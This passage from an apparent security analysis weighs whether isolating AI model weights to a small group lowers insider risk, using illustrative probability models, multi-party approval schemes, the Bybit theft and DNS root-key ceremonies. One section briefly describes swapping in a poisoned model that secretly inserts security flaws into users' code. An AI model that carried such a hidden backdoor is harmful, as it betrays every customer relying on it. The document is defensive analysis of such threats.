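A small group is also easier to warn and protect. If one of twelve engineers reports a suspicious approach, the developer can tell the other eleven the same day and look for related activity, so one clumsy offer could end the adversary's whole operation. When hundreds of people have access, a single failed approach reveals less about whom the adversary will try next. Security staff can also learn what normal work looks like for a dozen people and give them help that would be too expensive to provide to the whole company.

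But a warning helps only if the person recognises the approach. Collin presumably thought he was dealing with impatient users and a helpful contributor. In a close team, one recruited member could also tell an adversary about a colleague's divorce, debts or sick parent. Watt told the Journal that spies may look for personal secrets they can use for blackmail, as well as technical information.

If a determined state wants the weights, isolation probably raises the chance that any given person in a controlling role exposes them. The increase is likely to be smaller when the attackers are criminals, who can pursue easier targets elsewhere. Neither the studies of spies nor the public cases give a figure for the increase. Total risk can still fall if isolation cuts the number of people who could expose the weights from several hundred to a dozen.

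## A worked calculation of total risk before and after isolation

Nobody has measured how often employees of AI developers expose model weights, so every input in the following calculation is illustrative. Other fields offer little help. In a panel discussion published by CISAC (2017), a security research centre at Stanford University, the political scientist Scott Sagan recalled that a debate with the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn over how many guards a nuclear site needs made them realise that good empirical work on insiders was lacking. The calculation still shows how much the likelihood of betrayal among the people who still have access would have to rise before isolation stopped lowering the risk.

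### The formula and the break-even point

Suppose N people can each expose the weights, and each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay loyal that year is (1 − p)^N, as in Nevo's example of 50 employees, so the chance of at least one betrayal is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 1,000 people have plaintext access and p is 0.05%, the total risk is about 39%. If isolation leaves 20 people with access, each no more likely than before to betray the company, the risk falls to 1%. If pressure from adversaries makes each of them ten times as likely to betray it, the risk is 9.5%.

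The two arrangements break even when each of the 20 people has a yearly chance of about 2.5%, 49 times the original. When p is small, the break-even multiplier is close to the ratio of the headcounts, here 1,000 to 20.

| Arrangement | People and yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | 1,000 at 0.05% | 39% |
| Isolation, same chance per person | 20 at 0.05% | 1% |
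| Isolation, ten times the chance | 20 at 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Break-even | 20 at about 2.5% | 39% |
| Incomplete isolation | 20 at 0.5% and 100 at 0.05% | 14% |

In the last row, 100 researchers keep plaintext copies, each with the original chance of 0.05%. This raises the total risk from 9.5% to about 14%, still much lower than the original 39%. But a company where only 300 people had access before isolation would have started at 14%, so the same incomplete isolation would not reduce its risk.

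The starting headcount also changes the break-even multiplier. With 300 people at the start and 20 afterwards, it is about 15. If the company then finds that counting managers, identity administrators and on-call engineers raises the 20 to 40, the multiplier falls to about 7.5.

These yearly risks accumulate. Over five years at constant rates, the chance of at least one betrayal is 92% without isolation. With isolation, if 20 people have access and each is ten times as likely to betray the company as before, it is 39%, the same as the risk of a single year without isolation.

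The formula also assumes that people act independently, which makes isolation look more effective. A round of layoffs or a public scandal might turn several employees against the company at once. For a given p, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one betrayal, because more of the betrayals fall in the same years. In the extreme case where all 1,000 people always act together, the risk would be only 0.05%, and cutting the headcount wouldn't reduce it.

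This calculation assumes that one betrayal is enough for a theft. The economist Varian calls this a weakest-link system in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Requiring two people to approve each release changes the formula, because one honest person may then be enough to prevent a theft.

### A published estimate of the chance per person

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. He treated it as a yearly rate of leaks and converted that rate into a probability. Doing the same here would turn the 39% into about 33%.

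Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. His estimates range from about 0.0004% to 0.025% per person per year. The 0.05% in the example is about twice his highest value. With 1,000 people, his range gives a yearly risk of 0.4% to 22%.

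These estimates are a rough guide at best. Grimes deliberately used the largest plausible number of people, such as the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, which lowers the estimate of p. He also used only conspiracies that came to light, which raises it. Someone who reveals official wrongdoing also has different motives from someone who sells model weights.

The value of p has little effect on the comparison. At Grimes's lowest value, the break-even multiplier is 50 instead of 49. To judge whether isolation lowers the risk, a developer mainly needs to know how the chance per person changes, not how high it was initially. The developer does need p to judge whether isolation is worth the cost, because reducing a 0.4% risk is worth far less than reducing a 39% risk.

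### How the size of the group could change the chance

Grimes thought that conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people know about them, not because those people are unusually loyal. This supports isolation. But he also warned that removing conspirators rapidly could cause panic and disunity among the rest. In one version of his model, each person's chance of exposing the secret (p) rises as fast as the number of people (N) shrinks. Under the revised equations for groups of changing size in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), N times p then stays constant, so cutting the group achieves almost nothing.

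Grimes had no data showing that this happens. He was also thinking of conspirators being assassinated or otherwise removed, which would alarm the survivors much more than seeing colleagues lose access to a file.

The chance per person could also fall as the group shrinks. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding security staff at nuclear sites can increase the risk they are meant to reduce, partly because any of them might be an insider. Ghaffarzadegan simulated this argument in *How a System Backfires*. The simulation multiplies the size of the guard force by the chance of infiltration to get the number of infiltrators, and that chance rises when the force outgrows the organisation's ability to supervise it. With that ability held constant, hiring more guards first improved security and then worsened it.

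If the same relationship holds in reverse, a developer that cuts access from 1,000 people to 20 and keeps its security team at full strength should also lower the chance per person. Some 5.1 million Americans held government security clearances in 2014, and Sagan said in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* that vetting often becomes less reliable as more people need clearances.

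Models like these can support almost any conclusion if their inputs are guesses, as Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed in reply to Sagan. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn made each new guard multiply the others' effectiveness by 0.85 instead, and the force never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness rose to nearly 100% and stayed there as the force grew well beyond six guards. No public data showed which curve was right, and the same problem arises with isolation.

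Security measures may also change how insiders behave. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) include this reaction in their model in *Insider threat modeling*, and note that employees who feel distrusted may stop reporting suspicious behaviour or turn against the organisation. In their worked example, an organisation chooses between random audits, staff training and tools that detect unusual activity. Training scores best at −7.6, just ahead of the detection tools at −9.9.

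That ranking depends on a guess by Joshi and colleagues that an insider would choose a small attack 80% of the time when facing detection tools, but 20% of the time under training. Small attacks are harder to detect. If the mix of attacks under training applied to both, the detection tools would score about −0.5 and easily outrank training. A developer choosing how to supervise a small group faces the same difficulty, because the best choice depends on how the group would react.

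### An adversary who can approach only five people

The formula suits employees who act on their own initiative, because each additional person with access is another who might do so. It may suit recruitment by a foreign intelligence service less well, because the service has a limited number of recruiters and may be able to approach only a few people a year, however many have access.

Suppose the service can approach five people, and each approach has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. This is the same whether the service chooses from 1,000 people or from 20, so reducing the headcount alone would lower the chance only if fewer than five people remained and the service could not approach the same person twice.

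Protecting the small group can still help by making each approach less likely to succeed. If vetting, warnings and support reduce the success rate from 5% to 2%, the risk falls to 9.6%. But if the service responds to isolation by preparing each approach more carefully, and the rate instead doubles to 10%, the risk rises to 41%.

A developer may face both kinds of insider at once. If 1,000 people each have a 0.05% chance of acting on their own, and a foreign service also makes its five approaches, the combined risk is about 53% a year. Isolation that leaves 20 people, with both rates unchanged, reduces it to 23%. The break-even point is much lower than before, since the risk returns to 53% if the recruiter's success rate rises from 5% to just under 14%. A 49-fold rise in each person's chance of betrayal seems unlikely, but a determined state could plausibly come close to tripling its success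 rate.

### When the recruiter can choose

The calculation treats every employee as equally easy to recruit, but a larger pool of employees helps a recruiter because it is likely to contain more susceptible people.

Suppose that 2% of employees would agree half the time and the rest would never agree. A service that can't tell them apart has a 4.9% chance of success with five approaches, whatever the size of the pool. A service that can identify the susceptible people would find about 20 among 1,000 employees, and approaching five of them would succeed about 97% of the time. If isolation limits access to 20 people, there is a two-in-three chance that none of them is susceptible, and this service's chance of success falls to about 18%. Isolation therefore helps more if the service is good at identifying susceptible people.

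The recruiter also has to know who can expose the weights. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes a common type of security model in which the attacker observes the defences before choosing a target, and covers what a defender should do when unsure how much the attacker can see. Even partial secrecy about names lowers the risk. If on average half of the five approaches go to people who cannot expose the weights, the risk falls from 22.6% to about 12%.

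An adversary may respond to isolation by choosing another target. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) models a defender who divides resources among several locations and an attacker who sees the division before choosing one to attack. In the model, protecting one location more heavily makes an attack on the others more likely, and the defender sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended.

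This suggests that if isolation is incomplete, the chance for each of the 100 researchers with plaintext copies would rise above the original 0.05%. If it doubled because adversaries turned to them, the total risk would rise from 14% to 18%. The calculation therefore understates the danger of leaving readable copies outside the enclave.

The calculation treats the success rate of an approach as fixed, but that rate may depend partly on the defences, because recruits make their own choices. *Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games* (2022) includes an example in which an insider sees the defender's level of protection and decides how much information to sell before the outside attacker acts.

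### How harm per betrayal changes the comparison

Risk is commonly defined as probability multiplied by consequence, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats* applies this definition to nuclear weapons. Comparing probabilities alone assumes that a betrayal does the same harm before and after isolation. If the theft of one model's weights counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm before isolation is 0.39 units a year. After isolation, with 20 people each at ten times the original chance of betrayal, it is 0.095 units a year.

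The average betrayal would have to do about four times as much harm to cancel that gain, or nearly three times as much if 100 researchers keep plaintext copies. If the only threat is an adversary who makes five approaches a year with an unchanged success rate, isolation doesn't reduce the probability of betrayal, so any increase in harm per betrayal makes isolation worse than no isolation.

Harm may rise because someone in a controlling role may be able to tamper with a model as well as steal it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version of a model and substitutes it for the real one. The poisoned version might perform badly or secretly serve the attacker.

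A swap could do far more damage than a theft, because every customer would use the altered model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case, set in 2028, in which a poisoned coding model adds security flaws to its users' software for nine months before its developer notices. Nobody can then tell which software written in that time is safe.

Suppose a quarter of betrayals by people in controlling roles involved tampering, and tampering did ten times as much harm as theft. The average harm per betrayal would be 3.25 units and the expected harm about 0.31 a year, still below the 0.39 without isolation. If tampering did 14 times as much harm as theft, expected harm would be slightly higher with isolation than without it.

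But tampering is a danger even without isolation, because an administrator who can copy the weights on an ordinary server may also be able to replace them. Under isolation, most administrators lose that power if the loader accepts only weights that match a signed fingerprint, a defence similar to the one Banerjee and Aarne recommend against swaps. The calculation should therefore count only the harm that people in controlling roles can do beyond what those with access could do before.

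Many ways of tampering don't involve the loader. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger. Outsiders can plant it on public websites, and researchers with access to the later stages of training can add it directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions a news report that an intern had sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Isolating the inference servers doesn't change these risks, so they add the same harm to the totals before and after isolation.

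The 980 people who lose access to the weights can still leak the techniques behind a model. At the original rate, there is a 39% chance each year that at least one of them does. If a leaked technique does a tenth as much harm as stolen weights, this adds about 0.04 units a year to the total after isolation, which is not enough to change the result.

### What a developer would need to measure

A developer can count the people who could expose the weights, and can estimate the harm per betrayal from facts about its own systems, such as how many models share a loader. It is harder to measure how much isolation changes each remaining person's chance of betrayal, and what share of the risk comes from adversaries who choose their targets, but these two inputs determine whether isolation lowers total risk.

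Employees' reports of suspicious approaches would show whether adversaries target people in controlling roles after isolation. Not everyone reports an approach, but a developer could estimate how many do by staging some itself. Bunn similarly suggested collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers test the guards at nuclear sites. He warned that guards behave differently when they know they are being tested, and wanted independent teams to design the exercises. A fake bribe has a similar weakness, because refusing a stranger once is weak evidence of how someone would respond to months of friendship or a threat to a relative.

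Years without a known betrayal also provide some evidence, but it accumulates slowly. If 20 people went six years without one, a developer could say with 95% confidence that the yearly chance per person was below the break-even figure of 2.5%. Showing that it was below 0.5%, ten times the original chance, would take the same 20 people 30 years.

Ten developers with similar groups could reach the same results in about seven months and three years, respectively, by pooling their records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a US centre where AI companies and national security agencies would share information about threats, and it could collect these records too. But the results would hold only if the developers detected every betrayal, and a skilled spy would try to avoid detection.

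## Requiring several people to agree

The calculations so far assumed that one corrupt person is enough to expose the weights. That is often true of a build operator, a policy administrator or a holder of emergency access, the roles where the worry about concentrated risk is strongest. A developer can remove much of this power through multi-party approval, which requires two or more authorised people to consent to a sensitive action. An adversary then has to corrupt or deceive at least two of them, and either may report the attempt.

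### Who approves what

These rules usually take the form "m of n". Under a two-of-five rule, any two of five authorized people can approve an action. A three-of-five rule is harder to corrupt but easier to obstruct, because three absences can block an action instead of four.

With isolated weights, the two-person rule can cover three decisions: changing the loader's source code, signing the finished program, and editing the key release policy. Separation of duties goes further by assigning each decision to different people. Without it, the same two friends could approve all three, and the company would have six approvals on record from only two people.

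The choice of approvers determines which kinds of pressure the rule can withstand. Two approvers in one team share a manager, who can pressure both. Approvers in different teams still answer to the same chief executive, but an approver at another organisation can refuse that executive's orders. If the approvers live in different countries, no single government can easily compel them all.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues proposes two ways to enforce such a rule. In an approval workflow, software refuses to act until it has recorded enough approvals. This is fairly easy to build, but whoever administers the software may be able to add a false approval. Under split knowledge, each person holds only part of a secret, so no administrator can act alone. The draft lets each company decide which commands need two people, and a developer should include edits to the key release policy.

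Building these systems well may take years. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI security research. The experts considered access control and managing the keys that protect model weights highly important, but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in either. The sample was small, and most respondents rated only a few areas.

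Isolation makes shared approval practical because it replaces many acts of access with a few decisions. Suppose 300 researchers each open the weights twice a day. A two-person rule would require 600 approvals daily, and nobody would examine them properly. If the weights are isolated and the loader changes twice a month, with one policy edit each time, there are only 48 decisions a year, and several people can spend a day on each.

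However, the group can become too small to share approval. Bunn noted in his reply to Sagan that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. A developer that cuts its controlling roles to three people will struggle to find two independent approvers whenever one is on holiday.

### How a second approver changes the risk

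In the earlier example of 20 people, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 9.5%. The chance that nobody is corrupt is 90.46%, and the chance that exactly one person is corrupt is 9.09%. That leaves a 0.45% chance that at least two are corrupt, about a twentieth of the 9.5% chance that at least one is.

Even 0.45% may be too high for employees who act on their own initiative, because two of them would have to find each other before they could cooperate. But the figure comes from multiplying the individual chances, which is valid only if one person's corruption doesn't affect the chance of anyone else's. In practice, a recruiter who has won over one approver can ask which colleague is in debt, and an intruder who has taken over one laptop may be able to take over the next in the same way.

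A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several approvers at once. Suppose an event that produces both approvals has a 2% chance of happening each year. Combined with the 0.45% risk from other causes, the total risk is 1 − (0.9955 × 0.98), or about 2.4%, most of it from the common cause. The 2% is only illustrative, but whatever the true figure is, the total will be less than half a percentage point above it.

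Shared approval is still worthwhile, because most such events would also defeat a single approver. Counting these events in both cases, the total is 11.3% with one approver and 2.4% with two. Requiring a third approver helps much less. It cuts the chance that enough people are corrupt from 0.45% to 0.013%, but the total falls only to 2.0% if the same event can deliver the third approval as well. Halving the chance of such an event would do more, lowering the total to 1.4% with only two approvers.

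If any two people in the pool can approve an action, the chance that corrupt members can complete one rises from 0.45% to 1.7% when the pool grows from 20 people to 40. Splitting the 20 people into two groups of ten and requiring one approval from each lowers the chance to 0.24%, because two corrupt people in the same group can't complete an action.

In the earlier example of a foreign intelligence service that can approach only five people a year, requiring a second approver cuts the service's chance of success from 22.6% to 2.3%. If isolation leads the service to prepare more carefully, and this doubles the success rate of each approach, the chance is 41% with one approver and 8.1% with two. So a second approver can more than offset the effect of the extra preparation, provided that winning over the first person doesn't make the second much easier to reach.

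### What happened at Bybit

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, even though several people had to approve the transaction. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which stays disconnected from the internet. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but their approval gave the attackers control of the wallet.

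The signers used a web application from an outside supplier, Safe Wallet. Sygnia, a security company investigating for Bybit, traced the theft to malicious code from Safe Wallet's systems. It found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. A second investigator, Verichains, found that the code targeted Bybit and ran only under certain conditions, which helped it escape notice, according to Daily Security Review's *Lazarus Group Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Hack*.

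In a preliminary report published on 6 March, Safe Wallet blamed the theft on a developer's compromised laptop, which let the attackers reuse active login sessions and bypass multi-factor authentication (CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*). A public web archive captured the malicious code on 19 February, two days before the theft, and a later copy showed that the attackers had removed it, according to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

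None of these accounts suggests that a signer was dishonest. Adding more signers would probably not have helped, since they would have looked at the same altered display. The signers could also have consulted the hardware devices that held their keys, but they approved the transaction without checking its full details there, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Checking may have been difficult, because a small device can show a complex transaction as little more than a string of characters.

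Approvers at an AI developer could make the same mistake. They will probably read proposed changes to the loader in a shared code review tool. Anyone who controls that tool could show every reviewer a harmless version, and the company would then sign a different one. A developer can guard against this by giving the second approver a different job from the first. For example, one could read the source code while the other rebuilds it independently and compares the result with the measurement going into the key release policy. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to network connections in their draft, which requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers.

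The comparison is limited because Bybit's signers were approving what seemed to be a routine payment, whereas a new loader should be fairly rare and deserves attention. A developer can also require a waiting period, such as the 24 hours RAND recommends for sensitive code, and use it to compare versions before the program runs. This doesn't help if everyone relies on the same false display to make the comparison.

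### Sagan's warning about redundancy

Sagan had identified this weakness two decades earlier in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which gives three reasons why extra guards can make nuclear sites less secure.

The first is common-mode failure, also called common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan explains Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but each additional engine might also catch fire, and one fire can destroy the whole aircraft. Likewise, each extra guard at a nuclear site is another potential insider.

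The second is diffused responsibility, which Sagan called social shirking. People check less carefully when they believe others will check too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft, and Norman suspected that the large number was partly to blame, though he had no direct evidence.

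The third is that people who feel well protected may take chances they would otherwise avoid, just as drivers may go faster when they wear seat belts. A developer that requires two approvals might hire reviewers less carefully, or leave the encrypted weights in storage that many employees can reach.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation tested the second and third reasons as well as the danger from insiders. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from insiders. Risk-taking alone did not make the system backfire, but it left little margin against insiders. No public data show how strong these effects, or those of insiders, are in reality. Ghaffarzadegan also cites Yellman, who thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy.

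Sagan's point about insiders applies only partly to approvers. An extra armed guard can do harm alone, but an extra required approver can only refuse. Insider risk rises when more people are allowed to approve but the number of required approvals stays the same, as in the example of 40 people. His other two reasons apply fully, and the problems they identify are probably worse in software, where a reviewer can approve a change with one click.

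### The internet's root signing key

Some systems are designed to keep approvers independent. The best documented one protects the root key of the domain name system, the directory that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Computers use digital signatures to check that the directory's answers are genuine, and those signatures ultimately depend on this key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key.

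An outside key holder writes in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the key sits inside tamper-resistant hardware that never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects interference. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating the hardware takes three of seven "crypto officers". The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory. Another seven people each hold a share of a recovery key, and five of them must combine their shares to restore a backup.

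Each of the two sites has its own seven officers, and 21 people hold these roles in total. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by name and country, along with 12 backups. They come from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Zimbabwe.

An adversary who corrupted three officers at one site would still need help to use the key. The officers' smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes inside the secure facility, and the officers keep only the keys to those boxes. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, one member of staff follows a script, and a second watches for departures from it and records them. A third opens the safe containing the hardware, and a fourth opens the safe containing the officers' credentials. An outside auditor attends, and members of the public may apply to watch.

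These arrangements address much of Sagan's argument. The officers have different employers, so no single manager can pressure them all. One witness is assigned to check the script, which makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is paying attention. But the participants still share a room, a script and equipment, and a hidden fault in the equipment could mislead all of them.

The ceremony is also easier to check than a change to an enclave loader. The participants compare short fingerprints to confirm they are signing the right set of keys. A loader's approvers can compare fingerprints too, but, as with attestation, a match doesn't show that the code is safe. At least one approver has to understand what the code does. A developer can therefore copy the ceremony for signing and policy edits, but also needs skilled reviewers for loader changes.

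### Delay, lock-out and emergency exceptions

Independent approvers are slow to assemble. The root key's operator must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that a typical ceremony takes three to four hours and that an officer usually makes one or two trips a year. The operator invites more than the three officers it needs, in case a flight is late.

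A developer has to balance the danger of corrupt approvers against the danger of having too few available. The table assumes that each person has a 0.5% chance of being corrupt in a given year and is unavailable on 10% of days, independently of the others.

| Approvals required | Chance in a year that enough approvers are corrupt | Chance on a given day that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 9.5% | Near zero |
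| 2 of 20 | 0.45% | Near zero |
| 2 of 5 | 0.025% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0004% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | Near zero | 2.6% |

The smaller pools look good, but a common cause can make several people unavailable at once, just as it can make several dishonest. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the root key's operator added a plan for long periods when staff, key holders or buildings are unavailable. The plan lets the operator create signatures further ahead than usual and store them until it needs them. This avoids an outage, but the operator must then protect the stored signatures as well.

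Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if the officers cannot attend and there is no time to reschedule, staff film themselves drilling open the safe deposit boxes and carry on. Staff can therefore override the three-of-seven rule in an emergency, although doing so would be very conspicuous.

This is a reasonable choice for the internet's directory, where expired signatures could disrupt services around the world. An AI developer has less reason to make it. The developer may lose money and customers during an outage, but it can restore the service later, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights. It might accept a long outage before letting one person release the key, though it need not go as far as RAND's irrecoverable key policy.

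In practice, approvers are more likely to become careless than to disappear. If an honest colleague approves one harmful change in five without noticing the problem, the total risk in the example of 20 people with a 2% common cause rises from 2.4% to 4.2%. This is because a single corrupt person can sometimes get the second approval without an accomplice. Careless approvals are more likely when a company sends its approvers dozens of trivial requests.

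Staff may also find ways around the rule. Norman added this as a fourth problem to Sagan's three, noting that the most dedicated workers defeat security measures that keep them from doing their work, for instance by propping open a locked door. An engineer trying to restore a failed service at night may borrow a colleague's login. If this happens often, managers will probably come under pressure to create an official way to bypass the rule in emergencies, which one person could then abuse.

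Dual authorisation can be risky when public safety requires an immediate response, according to the NIST catalogue as quoted by Thiergart and colleagues. A developer can reduce the need for exceptions by letting one person revoke access but requiring several to grant it. An engineer who finds a flaw in the loader could immediately stop the key service from accepting that version. The developer could also approve a fallback version in advance, so that restoring the service doesn't require a new decision. A malicious employee could still cause an outage by revoking everything, but could not obtain the weights that way.

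### Approvers from outside the company

Outside approvers are the main defence if the company's own leaders order staff to release the key. They don't depend on the company for promotion, and a recruiter who has infiltrated one team may have no connection to them. Anthropic's idea of having other parties validate code and run key services would give outsiders this role.

Outside approvers can reduce the risk or add targets, depending on whether the rule requires an outsider's approval or lets it replace an employee's. Suppose a company adds five outsiders to its 20 employees, each with the same 0.5% chance of being corrupt. If any two of the 25 may approve, the chance that at least two are corrupt rises from 0.45% to 0.69%. If the rule requires two employees and one outsider, the chance that enough approvers are corrupt to meet it falls to 0.011%.

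The outsiders don't need to be especially trustworthy for this to work. Even if each were ten times as likely as an employee to be corrupt, the chance would be about 0.1%, still well below 0.45%. An adversary may well target them, particularly if their names are public and they lack the protection a company gives its staff. But corrupting an outsider gives the adversary only one of the approvals it needs.

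The larger risk is that outsiders approve things they can't judge. Few people outside the big AI and chip companies could review an enclave loader properly, and many of those few are employed by competitors. An outsider who signs whatever the company presents adds little protection against a false display like the one at Bybit. An outsider who rebuilds the program on separate equipment reduces the chance of a common-cause failure, which accounted for most of the remaining risk in the calculation.

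Outsiders can also block the key's release. A government could order an approver in its territory to refuse, or an approver could withhold consent as a bargaining tool. This is less likely if there are several outsiders in different countries and any one of them can give the required approval. That arrangement also gives an adversary more people to corrupt or deceive, but the adversary would still need two corrupt or deceived employees to release the key.

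## Vetting, monitoring and rotating a small group

Shared approval protects the weights only if most approvers are honest and pay attention. A developer can try to ensure this by vetting approvers before appointing them, monitoring and supporting them afterwards, and rotating them periodically. These measures don't have to make anyone incorruptible. In the earlier example of a foreign service that makes five approaches a year, isolation lowered the total risk as long as fewer than about 14% of approaches succeeded.

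### Screening before appointment

Screening works best against placed insiders, who may have to hide a contact or invent part of their past. But a capable intelligence service can choose a candidate who has nothing to hide except the recruitment. Screening can also uncover debts or past dishonesty that a recruiter could exploit. A developer filling 20 posts can interview each candidate's former colleagues and check every job on their CV, but doing this for hundreds of people would cost too much.

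Screening does little about people who change after they are hired. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects security failures from nuclear sites, armies, banks and bodyguard units. One case is Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee who had worked at a Russian plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

Recruiters also approach people already in the job. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Lyons (2026) described how the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel recruited an employee of its supplier, American Superconductor, in 2011 to hand over source code. The supplier lost more than $1 billion in market value, and its staff shrank from over 900 to under 300.

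### Why most people who fail a screening test are innocent

Spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate test mostly flags loyal people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical polygraph (lie detector) screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The example assumes the test is more accurate than the research supports.

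If examiners set the test to catch most spies, it catches eight of the 10 but also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, about 200 for every spy caught. A stricter threshold flags only 39 loyal employees but misses eight of the spies. It still flags about 20 loyal employees for each of the two spies it catches.

False alarms are easier to handle in a small group. Suppose 0.5% of candidates for controlling roles are placed agents, and the developer rejects everyone who fails the more sensitive test. It would need about 24 candidates to fill 20 posts, and the chance of appointing at least one agent would fall from 9.5% to 2.4%, compared with 7.7% under the stricter threshold. About four of the 24 would fail, almost certainly all of them innocent, and a security team could investigate four people thoroughly but not 1,600.

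If adversaries do concentrate on controlling roles, a failed test is also stronger evidence that a candidate works for one. About 40 innocent people fail for every agent caught if 0.5% of candidates work for an adversary, but about four if 5% do. Even then, a failed test alone would be a poor reason to reject someone.

These calculations overstate the polygraph's accuracy in screening. The National Research Council found that almost all the evidence on accuracy came from tests about specific incidents, such as mock crimes, and that screening is almost certainly less accurate. Well-resourced spies may also learn to beat the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph.

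The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, though it might deter some spies and prompt confessions. It also warned that too much faith in the test could lead an agency to relax its other precautions. In 2006–2007, the US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

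The base-rate problem applies equally to software that scores employees for risk. A developer should therefore treat a bad score as a reason to investigate, as the Council advised for the polygraph.

### What nuclear reliability programmes do

Nuclear organisations keep assessing people after appointing them. Personnel reliability programmes combine an initial review of a person's background and health with continuing observation by supervisors and colleagues. The organisation can suspend someone's access while it investigates a problem. Bunn and Sagan list the signs such programmes are meant to detect, including disgruntlement, drug abuse, mental health problems, personal difficulties and changing political loyalties.

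These programmes work best against people who decide on their own to betray their employer, because their behaviour often changes first. Someone being blackmailed by a recruiter may also show strain, but a trained agent will try to behave like an ideal employee.

The programmes depend on colleagues speaking up, which they often don't do. Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants, where he had unescorted access, though not to the most critical areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned some union members to look out if a holy war came. Plant rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members reported his. Yemen later arrested Mobley for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. There is no suggestion that he harmed a plant.

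Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure, in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. The study began with known saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many loyal employees behaved in the same ways. If many did, managers who acted on every such sign would raise false alarms, as the polygraph does.

The number of thefts a reliability programme prevents is hard to measure, because the people it removes never get the chance to steal anything. A dozen engineers who work together every day will notice when one of them changes, but they may hesitate to report a friend. Managers may also hesitate to report an enclave specialist they can't easily replace. Colleagues would find it easier to report a concern if it led to a short, blameless pause in someone's access instead of an accusation.

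### Vetted guards who became the threat

Bodyguards, like people in controlling roles, work close to what they protect. After India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered a crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, officials strengthened her protection against outside attackers. Two of her Sikh guards killed her that October. One was new to the post, and the other was a long-serving favourite of hers.

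Bunn and Sagan describe similar cases elsewhere. Pakistani military personnel working with al-Qaeda twice came close to killing President Pervez Musharraf. The principal guard of Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful Afghan official, killed him in 2011 after working with the family for seven years. In one database, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Guards may have had more opportunities to steal than other staff, so the figure doesn't show that they are less honest.

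The same danger applies to a developer's own security staff, who know which alerts work and who is being watched. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. A developer should have another department watch its security team, and keep that team from seeing inquiries about its own members.

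### Monitoring and integrity tests

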